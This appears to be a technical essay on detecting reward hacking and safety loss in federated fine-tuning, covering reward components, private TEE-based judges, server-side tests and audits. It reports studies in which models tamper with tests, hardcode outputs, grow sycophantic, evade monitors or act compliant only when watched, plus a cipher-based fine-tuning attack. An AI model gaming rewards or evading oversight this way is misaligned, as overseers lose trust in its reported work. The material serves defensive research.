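
### Separate reward components are more informative than their sum

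Many rewards combine several goals. In *FedMOA* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026), clients reward a correct answer, the required format and the right number of formatting tags. In the training curves for plain federated GRPO, the format and tag rewards rise almost at once to near their maximum, while the accuracy reward stays much lower and fluctuates.

A summed metric can rise while one of its components gets worse, as fluency did in FedRLHF's film reviews. A server that received the components separately would detect the fall immediately.

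FedMOA's results show that the combined reward can track accuracy only loosely. In a test where clients had different data and rewards, one change to the method raised accuracy on MATH from 62.6% to 64.0%, but the combined reward only from 0.775 to 0.776. A second change then raised accuracy by less, to 64.8%, but the combined reward by much more, to 0.827.

In a more serious case from centralized training, Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of five components, including rewards for correct answers and for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for wasteful searching. The training score climbed to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. About 88% of answers were still supported by the retrieved text. To remedy this, Verma made the components other than correctness count only when the answer was at least partly correct.

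A FedMOA server receives the names of the components and the weight each client currently gives them, but not their values, which Wang and colleagues plot separately. Each client adjusts its weights during training. The server treats a low weight on accuracy as a sign that accuracy has nearly stopped improving because the client has learned the task, and gives that client more influence. But the weight also falls when successive accuracy gradients point in conflicting directions, as they might with an unreliable grader, so a client that is making no progress could gain influence.

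Wang and colleagues also point out that answers did not get longer, and conclude that reward hacking did not drive the gains. Stable length is good evidence against padding, but many other hacks don't require longer answers. In the GRIFT experiments, length did not distinguish hacks from honest answers.

### Why the proxy reward needs a second score

Separate components are still proxy rewards, and any of them can have a flaw. Suppose two clients each record the rewards 1, 1, 0, 1 in that order. All three passes at the first client are correct answers, but two of the three at the second exploit a faulty test, so the true mean reward is 0.75 at the first and 0.25 at the second. Every statistic computed from these lists is the same for both clients, including the mean, the spread, the full histogram and the order of the rewards. Sending more statistics, or more precise ones, therefore cannot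 reveal the difference. A suspicious pattern, such as a sudden jump, may justify a closer look, but it cannot establish whether the passes are correct answers.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a centralized test in which a model can earn the training reward without solving the problem. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns both its solution and the file that tests the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, checks the solution against the original problem. In one example, the model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It failed, and instead wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and changed the target to 175.

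Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to hack the reward. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model in Fed-GRPO's diagnostic run, which ended with a hacking rate of about 60%. Its true reward stopped improving around when the hacking began. If a server had received only the proxy reward, the result could have looked like successful learning.

Selecting data by proxy reward fails for the same reason. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from a stronger model and kept only those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept were hacks, and several models that had not produced hacks before learned to do so after training on this set, followed by reinforcement learning.

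A second check can reveal when the training reward rises without the answers improving, provided the check has different flaws from the reward and isn't used in training. The client could apply it to a sample of the model's answers and report how many passed the training reward, the second check or both. If the pass rate on the training reward rises from 50% to 80% while the rate on the second check stays at 45%, the server's operator has reason to investigate.

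The right check depends on the task. In Countdown-Code, every hack alters either the test or the numbers and target that define the problem, so comparing the returned files with the originals catches them all. For ordinary programming, the client could keep some tests hidden from the model. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in code, found that some honest solutions failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, and that in three cases a solution that exploited poorly chosen tests passed the hidden ones too.

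Open-ended answers need another judge. Every 50 steps, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures how often the training reward model and a "gold" reward model agree on which of two new answers is better. A client could report this agreement rate, replacing the "gold" model with a reward model built on a different language model. Phones may lack the computing resources to run such a judge; the independent judge in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has 235 billion parameters.

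Each client's sample can be small if many clients take part. With 20 answers, one client's pass rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The average over 1,000 such clients has a standard error of about 0.35 points if their answers vary independently. The server needs only the totals, so this works with secure aggregation, but the average would again hide a problem at a few clients.

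The server should not use the second score to weight clients. If it did, training would favor whatever raises that score, even where the score is flawed, and the score would gradually become another proxy reward.

### Mistakes and false reports

An honest client can send wrong numbers. Verma describes a bug that counts padding tokens, the blanks that fill unused space after an answer, as part of the answer. This distorts the loss and the KL divergence without causing an error message. Clients may also measure KL divergence from different models, such as the original model or the current round's global model, which would make their reports not comparable.

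A dishonest client has more to gain when its report determines its weight. If five Fed-GRPO clients each have a spread of 0.3, each gets a fifth of the total weight. If one claims a spread of 3, it gets 71%. Guo and colleagues describe no check on these reports, but a server could easily add some. A pass/fail reward cannot have a spread above 0.5, apart from a small correction for group size, and capping the claim at 0.5 would reduce that client's weight to 29%. A mean reward of 0.9 allows a spread of at most 0.3, so reports of a 0.9 mean and a 0.5 spread are inconsistent. If the server receives individual updates, it could also question a client that claims a large spread but has changed unusually few parameters.

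Trusted hardware on the client could prove that an agreed program, using an agreed reward model, calculated the metrics from the same answers that the client trained on. This would rule out invented numbers and altered software. It would not show that the prompts came from real users or that the reward measured quality correctly, so a client whose model exploits a loophole in the reward model would still pass the check.

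## Can private prompts and outputs be analysed without reading them?

Developers who see a sudden jump in a training metric normally look at some examples to find the cause. For cases where the examples have to stay on people's phones, *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) proposes training a second model to write artificial examples that resemble the private ones. Google has since built systems in which a language model reads the real text on protected hardware and staff see only totals.

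### Artificial examples in place of real ones

A developer using this method first decides which real examples would be useful to see, such as those from users for whom the product works badly. The phones then use federated learning and differential privacy to train a generative model on only those examples, and the developer reads the model's output.

Augenstein and colleagues tested the idea on a bug they deliberately introduced. A phone keyboard splits each sentence into words before its model learns from them. The bug joined the first two words in 10% of sentences, so the start of "Good day to you" could be read as a single word, "good day", which the model didn't know. In a real product, developers would see unknown words become more common without knowing why.

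The simulated phones held posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The phones trained a small model to spell out unknown words letter by letter. Without the bug, the model's most probable words were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". With the bug, "i have" and "i am" came first, and seven of the top ten entries contained a space. Anyone reading the list would suspect the word splitter. The privacy guarantee was fairly loose, with ε = 9.22.

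In a second test, half of the phones inverted the colors of handwritten characters before recognizing them. One image generator learned from users whose characters the phones recognized well, and another from users whose characters they often got wrong. Comparing the two generators' images made the inversion obvious. The simulation used only ten users per round and too little noise for real privacy. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that 1,000 users per round, from a population of two million, would allow an ε between about 1.5 and 2.4 without making the images worse.

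The same method might expose some kinds of reward hacking. If phones trained one generator on their highest-reward answers and another on the rest, a habit like ChatGPT's goblins would probably show up in the first generator's text. But the planted bugs were common and easy to recognize even in crude samples. Augenstein and colleagues left for future work the faults that affect only a little data. Generated answers also cannot show whether the real ones are accurate, because a wrong drug dose may be the generator's own mistake.

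They also left detecting bias in training data for later, but they sketched a method. A model trained on public data would identify the private examples to which it assigned low probability, and a second model would be trained to imitate them. The second model's output would show what the public data lacked.

### A language model reads and the provider counts

Google's October 2025 system analyzes the real text instead of imitating it. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes the design. It is a form of federated analytics, which computes statistics over many devices without collecting their raw data for inspection.

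Before uploading anything, a phone checks that the encryption key comes from a key service that runs published code inside a TEE. It then encrypts the data and attaches an access policy. The policy states which programs may process the upload, which privacy settings they must use and how many times the upload may contribute to a result. A public log records every policy, so outsiders can check what the programs do.

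When Google runs an analysis, the key service releases decryption keys only to the programs on the list, which also run inside TEEs. One program uses the language model Gemma 3 4B to assign each upload to a category. It resets the model after every upload so that nothing carries over from one person's text to the next. Another program counts the uploads in each category and adds noise, and only these differentially private totals leave the TEE.

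The access policy does not specify the prompt given to Gemma, so staff can change it after phones have uploaded their data. They cannot do this in Google's newer system for training keyboard models. The noise protects each upload whatever the prompt, even one written to single out a particular person. But in the example policy that Cheu and colleagues print, each upload can contribute to only one result, so a follow-up prompt would need new uploads.

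*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports that Google uses the system in Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. The system analyzes some transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. The totals show what people record, such as reminders, notes to themselves or business meetings.

How strongly this protects a user depends on how often their phone uploads. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as ε = 1 per user, but Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two descriptions agree only if each user contributes one upload. Ten uploads from one user could raise that user's ε to 10. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system group uploads by user and time period.

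They also acknowledge that the system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its timing. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, note that TEEs of the kind used for Recorder leave this problem to software developers. *TDXRay* showed that such leaks could let a machine's operator infer prompts given to a language model inside an Intel TEE. According to Intel's security notice about that work, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), developers can mitigate such attacks in the software that runs inside the TEE.

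### Adding encryption that survives a broken TEE

The system that Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026 reduces this dependence on hardware. Phones encrypt their numbers so that the server can add them up without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold what the server needs to decrypt the noisy total, but nothing that would decrypt an individual contribution. *Willow* (2024) describes a protocol of this type. The calculation still runs inside a TEE, but someone who broke into it would find only encrypted contributions.

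Gascón and Raykova want to use such analytics to detect problems in models that run on phones. These include drift, as when a translation model handles new regional slang poorly, and hidden bias, as when an image classifier is less accurate in the lighting common in certain places. They also want to measure real-world error rates, such as how often people ignore suggested replies that are correct but socially awkward.

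They plan to use the system for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device protection against unwanted content. Google would receive totals of metadata about how well the classifiers work and use them to adjust the thresholds for warnings, while the content stayed on the phone. This metadata will probably reveal false alarms more readily than misses, because a user may dismiss a mistaken warning, which the phone can count, but a harmful image the classifier misses triggers no warning.

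The extra encryption limits what the server can compute. The server can add encrypted numbers, but a language model in the TEE needs decrypted text. A provider that wanted both the extra encryption and analysis by a language model would have to run a small model on the phones.

### A proposal for checking rewards

The October 2025 design could help a provider look for reward hacking in federated fine-tuning, but this use is an untested proposal. In the nearest published idea, Lagzdin and Ramage suggest running a language model inside the TEE to rate the summaries that Recorder generates on the phone. Tandon's slides from a later talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, still list automatic rating as future work.

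Clients would encrypt and upload a sample of the prompts and answers they had trained on, along with the rewards. A judge in the TEE, built on a different language model from the reward model, would rate each answer without seeing its reward. The provider would receive four totals. Here are invented figures for 100,000 answers at two points in training:

| | Judge rates it well | Judge rates it poorly |
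|---|---|---|
| Round 10, high reward | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Round 10, low reward | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Round 30, high reward | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Round 30, low reward | 5,000 | 15,000 |

High-reward answers rise from 50% to 80% of all answers, but the share of them that the judge rates poorly also rises, from 10% in round 10 to 25% in round 30. The clients' models may therefore be exploiting their rewards. With ε = 1 per upload, the noise would typically change each total by only one or two answers.

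Unlike a second check that clients run themselves, a judge in the TEE needs no computing power on the phone and does not require the server to trust clients' reports of the verdicts. The server would still have to trust clients to upload the answers they actually trained on. Fake uploads would distort the totals, but they would not weaken anyone else's privacy.

With FedDPO, clients would upload preference pairs, and the judge would pick the better answer in each. If one upload is the privacy unit, the provider could get separate totals for each hospital without exposing any single record. The provider could then spot a hospital that had swapped its "preferred" and "rejected" columns, because the judge's choices would differ from most of its labels.

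The judge could also look for biases that all clients share, for instance by counting answers that assume a doctor is a man.

Computing power limits which models can be the judge for now. Tandon reports that Google's production runs use only Gemma 3 4B on ordinary processors, in batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs. Models with more than 20 billion parameters will need protected graphics chips or similar hardware, which Google is working to add.

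### Unexpected and rare failures

A judge can count a failure only if somebody has thought of it first. For example, a judge asked whether answers are helpful and correct might approve every answer that mentions a goblin.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes Urania, a more open-ended method that Google has also developed. It groups similar conversations, finds keywords that are common within each group, and has a language model summarize the group from those keywords alone. With stronger privacy settings, the groups become fewer and less precise. Language models acting as evaluators still preferred the private summaries to ordinary ones, and did so up to 70% of the time in one comparison. Knop and Liu think that using only general, frequent keywords made the summaries more focused. Relying on frequent keywords is a drawback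 for oversight, though, because new failures are usually rare at first.

Rare failures can also go unreported when the model names the categories itself. A category's name might reveal that a particular person is in the data, so the system releases the name only if the category's noisy count passes a threshold. In Tandon's illustration, the system withholds the category "alien encounter". If the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 5 and the privacy guarantee's permitted failure probability δ is one in a million, the threshold is about 25 uploads. Splitting the same privacy budget among five questions, each with three levels of detail, raises the threshold to about 100. A provider that names the failure in advance avoids the threshold, but a count of three would still be hard to distinguish from noise.

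Less noise does not necessarily make the results more useful. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could answer factual questions about a collection of chats when given only private releases. The paper's own system uses a list of the analyst's questions to choose which attributes to record, then releases an artificial table with similar statistics. The table below gives the share of questions answered correctly for WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. "Flat categories" is the paper's version of the method used in Recorder.

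| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urania | 6.0% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Flat categories | 45.3% | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| SHIP | 63.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |

Raising ε from 1 to 10 hardly helped any of the methods, so most of the missing information was probably lost when the systems reduced conversations to categories or keywords, not when they added noise. Urania was not designed for such detailed questions, and Chen and colleagues concede that the way they labeled the correct answers may favor SHIP. SHIP also failed to recover the order of topics in long conversations. A provider that wanted to know whether an assistant grows more flattering during a conversation would do better to ask the judge that yes-or-no question about each conversation.

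### Errors that nobody can read

When failures are rare, most of a judge's flags can be false alarms, as with the self-harm classifier in split learning, and the number of flags is then far higher than the number of failures. Suppose 2% of high-reward answers are hacks, and the judge flags 90% of the hacks and 5% of the honest answers. It would flag 6.7% of all high-reward answers, more than three times the true share of hacks.

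If the provider knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that in this case becomes

$$\text{share of hacks} = \frac{f - a}{s - a}$$

where *f* is the share of answers flagged, *s* the share of hacks that the judge catches and *a* the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags. With the numbers above, this gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct.

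To estimate *s* and *a*, people have to label some of the answers that the judge has rated, and they cannot do this with private text. The provider could measure the error rates on public examples instead, but even a small difference between the public and private rates would make the correction wrong. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of honest private answers rather than the 5% measured on public ones, it flags 4.7% of all private answers, and the formula gives a share of hacks slightly below zero, so the provider would conclude that there was no hacking.

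Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that these rates can differ greatly depending on which model wrote the answers. He measured how well a judge separated right from wrong answers to biology questions, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence.

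The global model changes every round, so error rates measured early in training may not hold later. Training could even make the judge less accurate, if the judge also tends to overrate answers that exploit a reward model.

Volunteers could help by letting people read some of their answers. In an example by Lee and colleagues, a judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and about 200 human labels narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points. That range is far too wide to measure a 2% failure rate, but it might be enough to notice that a quarter of high-reward answers are bad.

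These totals cover only people who agree to upload. If a fifth of users agree and 1% of the answers they receive are hacks, while the rate for everyone else is 5%, the provider would measure 1% when the true average is 4.2%. Such a gap is plausible because people who ask about illness or debt may be less willing to upload their conversations, and the reward model may have different flaws on those subjects.

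### What privacy and safety each stand to gain

The strongest privacy argument is that the main alternative relies on language models to remove personal details. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, summarizes how people use Claude and applies several layers of filtering. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats. The share fell to 2% in a test with 100,000 chats and Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged the risk, and an outside audit it reported in August 2026 did not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker with the motives and access they describe. One of them works at Google and helped design its rival system, but they are right that differential privacy guarantees a limit on what the totals can reveal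 about one upload, whatever an attacker adds to the data.

The privacy objection is that private text leaves the phone at all. People who joined federated training because their conversations would stay on their devices would have to agree to this change. The noise also protects only individuals, so staff could still ask which political views are common among all users. The public log would not record that question, because the prompt is not in the access policy. A provider could put the judge's prompt into the policy so that outsiders could see the question, but it could not then change the question after the upload.

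A judge in a TEE can help with safety because it evaluates real prompts and the answers that clients rewarded, whereas a provider that tests the global model has to guess what people ask. However, a reassuring total may replace closer inspection. The judge is an automated evaluation, like those that missed ChatGPT's sycophancy, and nobody can inspect its mistakes.

If a total looked worrying, the provider would therefore need text that people can read. It could ask volunteers for examples, or use the 2019 idea of training a generator with differential privacy, but only on answers with high rewards and poor ratings. Cheu and colleagues already plan to add synthetic data generation to their system. The generator might show staff what the clients' models had learned to do if it had 20,000 such answers, as in the invented figures for round 30, but with only a few dozen, the noise needed to protect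 each person would hide the pattern.

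## What does testing the global model between rounds catch?

The server can test the global model between rounds by writing its own prompts and reading the responses, even if it never sees a client's prompts. These tests work even when secure aggregation hides every client's update, and they don't require anyone to upload private text. They also don't weaken differential privacy, because the privacy guarantee covers anything anyone later does with the noisy model. However, the server needs a complete model, which some forms of split learning don't give it.

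### A check after every round

Suppose the provider assembles a fixed set of public prompts before training starts. Some ask for help with dangerous tasks, some come in pairs that differ only in a person's name, and others test knowledge and reasoning. After each round, the server runs the new global model on every prompt before sending the model to any client.

The server also estimates the KL divergence from the starting model, since over-optimization tends to set in as this grows. It has the new model write *n* answers and averages how much more probable the new model makes each one than the starting model does, on a log scale:

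$$\widehat{KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{\pi_{new}(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_{ref}(y_i|x_i)}$$

If three answers have log ratios of 5, 2 and −1, the estimate is 2. Unlike the KL figures that clients report, this estimate always uses the same starting model and the same prompts.

The provider then accepts the new model, reads its answers more closely, or rolls back by sending the previous model to a fresh set of clients. It can also accept part of a change. *BaFFLe* (2020), which presents a method for detecting backdoors (behaviors that appear only on particular inputs), describes a federated round with a learning rate that sets how far the global model moves toward the clients' average. A provider with mild doubts could halve that rate so the model moves only half as far.

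Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss a slow decline in safety. If a model complies with 10.8% of 500 harmful requests, that rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the rate then rose by 0.2 points per round, each rise would be far too small to distinguish from chance, but after 100 rounds the rate would be about 31%. Comparing against the starting model would show a 4-point rise by round 20.

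Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, saw both sudden and slow declines in true performance during centralized training. When a model learned to exploit programming tests, its true performance collapsed early and abruptly. With sycophancy, true performance tracked reward for a long time before the two diverged. A provider therefore needs to compare each new model with both the previous round's model and the starting model.

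A failed test doesn't identify the clients responsible. Under secure aggregation, the server could split the next round's clients into two groups, sum each group's updates separately, and test both resulting models. If the server receives individual updates, it can test each one. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), the server tests each client's model on the server's own validation data and pays only the clients whose updates pass. The paper's experiments used 100 simulated clients and small sets of images.

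### What unfiltered client data can do to safety

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, measured how much safety a model can lose when nobody filters the clients' data. They argue that private text often contains harmful material without anyone meaning harm, as when a developer debugs insecure code. Ten simulated clients trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 rounds of DPO, two clients at a time. About 40% of the 16,000 prompts were harmful. The table compares the original model with models trained on the raw data and on data that each client had first cleaned.

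| Test | Original model | Raw data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests that succeed (AdvBench) | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts that succeed (DAN) | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Jailbreaks adapted to the model that succeed (TAP) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Unsafe requests it fully answers (XSTest) | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| Safe requests it fully answers (XSTest) | 92.8% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
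| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.9% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.6% | 57.9% | 59.1% |

With raw data, the model complied with almost three times as many direct harmful requests. Most of the loss of truthfulness also came from the harmful data, since the model scored 45.8% on truthfulness after training on the harmless part alone. But a provider that tracked only general knowledge would have seen a drop of less than two points, and one that used only the fixed jailbreak prompts would have seen an apparent improvement in safety.

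The size of these changes is a poor guide to what real users would cause, because Zhu and colleagues created some of the harmful examples by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset. This pushes the model toward harm more consistently than most people's conversations would. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that in centralized training, even benign examples can weaken a model's safety, and that they are hard to filter out because they don't look harmful.

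Each client cleaned its data by running a 25-million-parameter classifier, small enough for a phone, over its prompts. When the classifier flagged a prompt, the client made a standard refusal the preferred answer and the original answer the rejected one. This worked better than deleting the flagged examples, which left the model complying with 25.6% of direct harmful requests. The classifier judges only whether a prompt is unsafe, so it would not stop clients from rewarding padding or flattery.

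### Working out what the training rewarded

The server can compute DPO's reward for any text from the new and starting models, and the same formula gives an estimate of what other training with a KL penalty rewarded. For a single prompt *x*, such training looks for the answer probabilities π(*y*) that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right]$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the derivative with respect to π(*y*) must be the same for every answer. That derivative is *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π<sub>new</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) − β. If *c*(*x*) stands for its common value plus β, then

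$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{new}(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + c(x)$$

The server does not know *c*(*x*), but this term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the server subtracts one answer's reward from another's for the same prompt.

Suppose a test prompt asks whether it is a good idea to quit a job and sell candles. The provider writes a flattering answer, "What a brilliant idea!", and a candid one, "That's risky without savings." These probabilities are invented:

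| Answer | Starting model | New model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.001 | 0.004 | 1.39 |
| Candid | 0.002 | 0.001 | −0.69 |

The log ratios differ by 2.08. With β = 0.1, the flattering answer's reward is about 0.21 higher, which corresponds to people preferring flattery 55% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. One pair is weak evidence, so the provider would use several hundred pairs on different subjects. The two answers in a pair should be about equally long, because log ratios add up over tokens.

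After federated averaging, this estimate is only approximate. The combined model would reflect the exact average of the clients' rewards if every client reached its own optimum with the same β and the server averaged the models' log probabilities. In practice, clients stop before they reach the optimum, and the server averages weights, which has nearly the same effect only while the weights change little. If clients measure the KL penalty from each round's global model, the same reward also pushes the model further every round, so the estimate keeps growing even though nobody's preferences have changed. The sign of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size. The estimate can also hide disagreement among clients.

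*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method that doesn't need ready-made pairs of answers. For each prompt, the trained model writes one answer and the starting model writes four. A separate network scores all five and learns to pick out the trained model's answer. If that answer scores 2 and the others score 0, the network gives it a 65% chance of being the trained model's. The ideal scores are again the log ratios plus a constant for each prompt, so they rank answers to the same prompt in the same order as the reward did.

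In centralized tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed and true rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical ranking. Beigi and colleagues then split the network's score into features people can interpret. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found features for wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

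Finding these features takes roughly 100 to 500 examples of known hacks, so the method is less useful against a hack that nobody has anticipated. Reconstruction also worked best with about 50,000 pairs of answers, which would take a lot of computation to process after every round. A provider might use it only for rounds in which a simpler test has found signs of a problem.

### Do hacks learned on private prompts appear on public ones?

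Public tests can reveal a hack only if the model also uses it on public prompts. In the Countdown-Code experiments, Khalifa and colleagues trained models on a task they could pass by tampering with the test, and found that hacking spread to HumanEval, a public programming benchmark. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model judged to be hacks rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. On HumanEval, the models instead wrote the expected outputs directly into their programs, which a provider that looked only for altered test files would have missed.

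Reward hacking can also spread between unrelated tasks. In the adversarial auditing experiments, Beigi and colleagues rewarded one model only for exploiting programming tests, and its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised cheating on programming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. These models were trained to find flaws in a reward while evading a detector, so hacking may spread less after ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude models that had learned to hack programming tasks then cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code, according to a summary by Khalifa and colleagues.

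In other experiments, bad behavior stayed tied to particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On standard test questions unrelated to code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, for example deceptive or malicious. With instructions to format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% were. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. None of the model's answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

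These results matter for federated learning because averaging combines a faulty client's training with that of many others. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the data for one training run rather than averaging separately trained models, so applying their results to federated learning is an inference. If it holds, the averaged model may show no sign of a hack on standard tests but still use it on prompts like those on which the client's model learned it.

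The provider can prepare for this because it usually wrote the app that wraps the private prompts, so it knows the app's instructions, form fields and answer format. It can ask each test question both on its own and inside that template. A hospital could supply a blank version of its patient notes for the same purpose.

The test prompts should also cover the same subjects as clients' prompts, in similar proportions. Suppose the model exaggerates a drug's benefits in 40% of its answers about medication. If 30% of clients' prompts concern medication, 12% of the answers they receive have this fault. If only 2% of the test prompts concern medication, the tests find the fault in 0.8% of answers, or four out of 500. A provider that learned the 30% figure from federated analytics could correct for the mismatch by giving the medication results more weight, but only if its tests included questions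 about medication.

### What auditors lose without the training data

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover why a model behaved oddly. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws and for keeping its motive secret. It also learned to exploit the other five.

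Three of the four auditing teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the explanation, after 1.5, 10 and 31 hours of researchers' time. The fourth team could only prompt the model. It spent more than 70 hours without finding the explanation and identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviors.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data. But the team that needed 10 hours had used the model only through prompts, so its advantage over the fourth team probably came mostly from the data. The 10-hour team had the model continue an imaginary private notepad about what not to mention, and noticed repeated references to reward models. It was about to search the training data for such terms when a search for two invented names turned up the key documents. A federated server could use the same notepad prompt, but it would have no client data to search.

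The experiment probably overstates how useful training data is, because some of the documents stated the flaws outright, which a client's preference pairs would not do. The model had also learned to hide its motive, so prompting it revealed less than it would after ordinary training.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured the value of the data more systematically. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4 with a set of tools, gave risk scores to eight models with deliberately harmful fine-tuning and five with harmless fine-tuning, auditing each model 20 times. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a harmful model gets a higher risk score than a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column is the share of harmful models the auditor caught while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the harmless ones.

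| What the auditor could do | Ranking score | Harmful models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Question the models before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Run a fixed safety benchmark | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| Read individual training examples | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Question both models, read examples and adapt the benchmark to them | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| Use every tool, including summaries of all the training data | 0.811 | 56.2% |

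The training data helped the auditor most in choosing what to ask. In one attack, fine-tuning had taught the model a cipher. The auditor learned the cipher from a few training examples and used it to ask how to make a bomb, and the model gave a harmful reply. The same model looked fairly safe when the auditor questioned it in plain English.

A federated server can query both models and run fixed benchmarks, but Egler and colleagues did not test that combination without access to the training data. They also chose attacks that are hard to detect, so an ordinary tendency to pad answers might be easier to find. However, their auditor had trouble judging harmless fine-tuning that had slightly weakened a model's safety, and unfiltered client data could easily weaken it in the same way.

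### When good test scores mislead

Models can also behave differently on prompts that look like tests. Beigi and colleagues cite evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues that a model can appear compliant when monitored and pursue other aims when it is not. Fixed test questions are easy to recognize if they are short and lack the app's usual instructions. Using real conversations from volunteers would make the tests more realistic. The provider could also replace some of the questions every few rounds and keep the rest for comparison over time.

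A provider that keeps only the rounds with the best test scores may also favor hacks that its tests miss. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) penalized every hack that a monitor detected, and the resulting model used an undetected kind in about 26% of its attempts. Rejecting an occasional bad round creates much less pressure toward undetected hacks than penalizing answers throughout training, but the pressure grows if the provider saves every round and releases the one with the best score.

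Luck also inflates the best round's score. With a standard error of 1.4 points and independent errors, the best of 100 equally safe rounds would look about 3.5 points safer than it was. A second set of tests that the provider never uses to accept or reject a round would give a fairer measure of safety before release.

None of these server tests covers a personal adapter that stays on a client's phone. The phone could run public tests on the global model with its adapter, but 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take almost three hours at 10 tokens per second. If each phone answered only 25 questions, it would finish in about eight minutes, and secure aggregation could add up the results from many phones. The total would not reveal a few bad adapters. Each phone could check its own adapter by answering the same 25 questions with the adapter switched off, comparing the two sets of answers,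 and no longer using the adapter if it made them much worse.

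## What can be read from the aggregated adapter?

Prompting reveals a fault only if it appears in the model's answer, so the server may also want to examine the weights. In federated LoRA fine-tuning, the server holds the frozen base model and can keep the global adapter from every round, so it can compare the model before and after training, which researchers call model diffing. They developed their tools on models that one party had fine-tuned in a single run, whereas a global adapter combines the training of many clients, and the method of combining affects what the server can still learn from the adapter.

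### Averaged factors can lose what the clients learned

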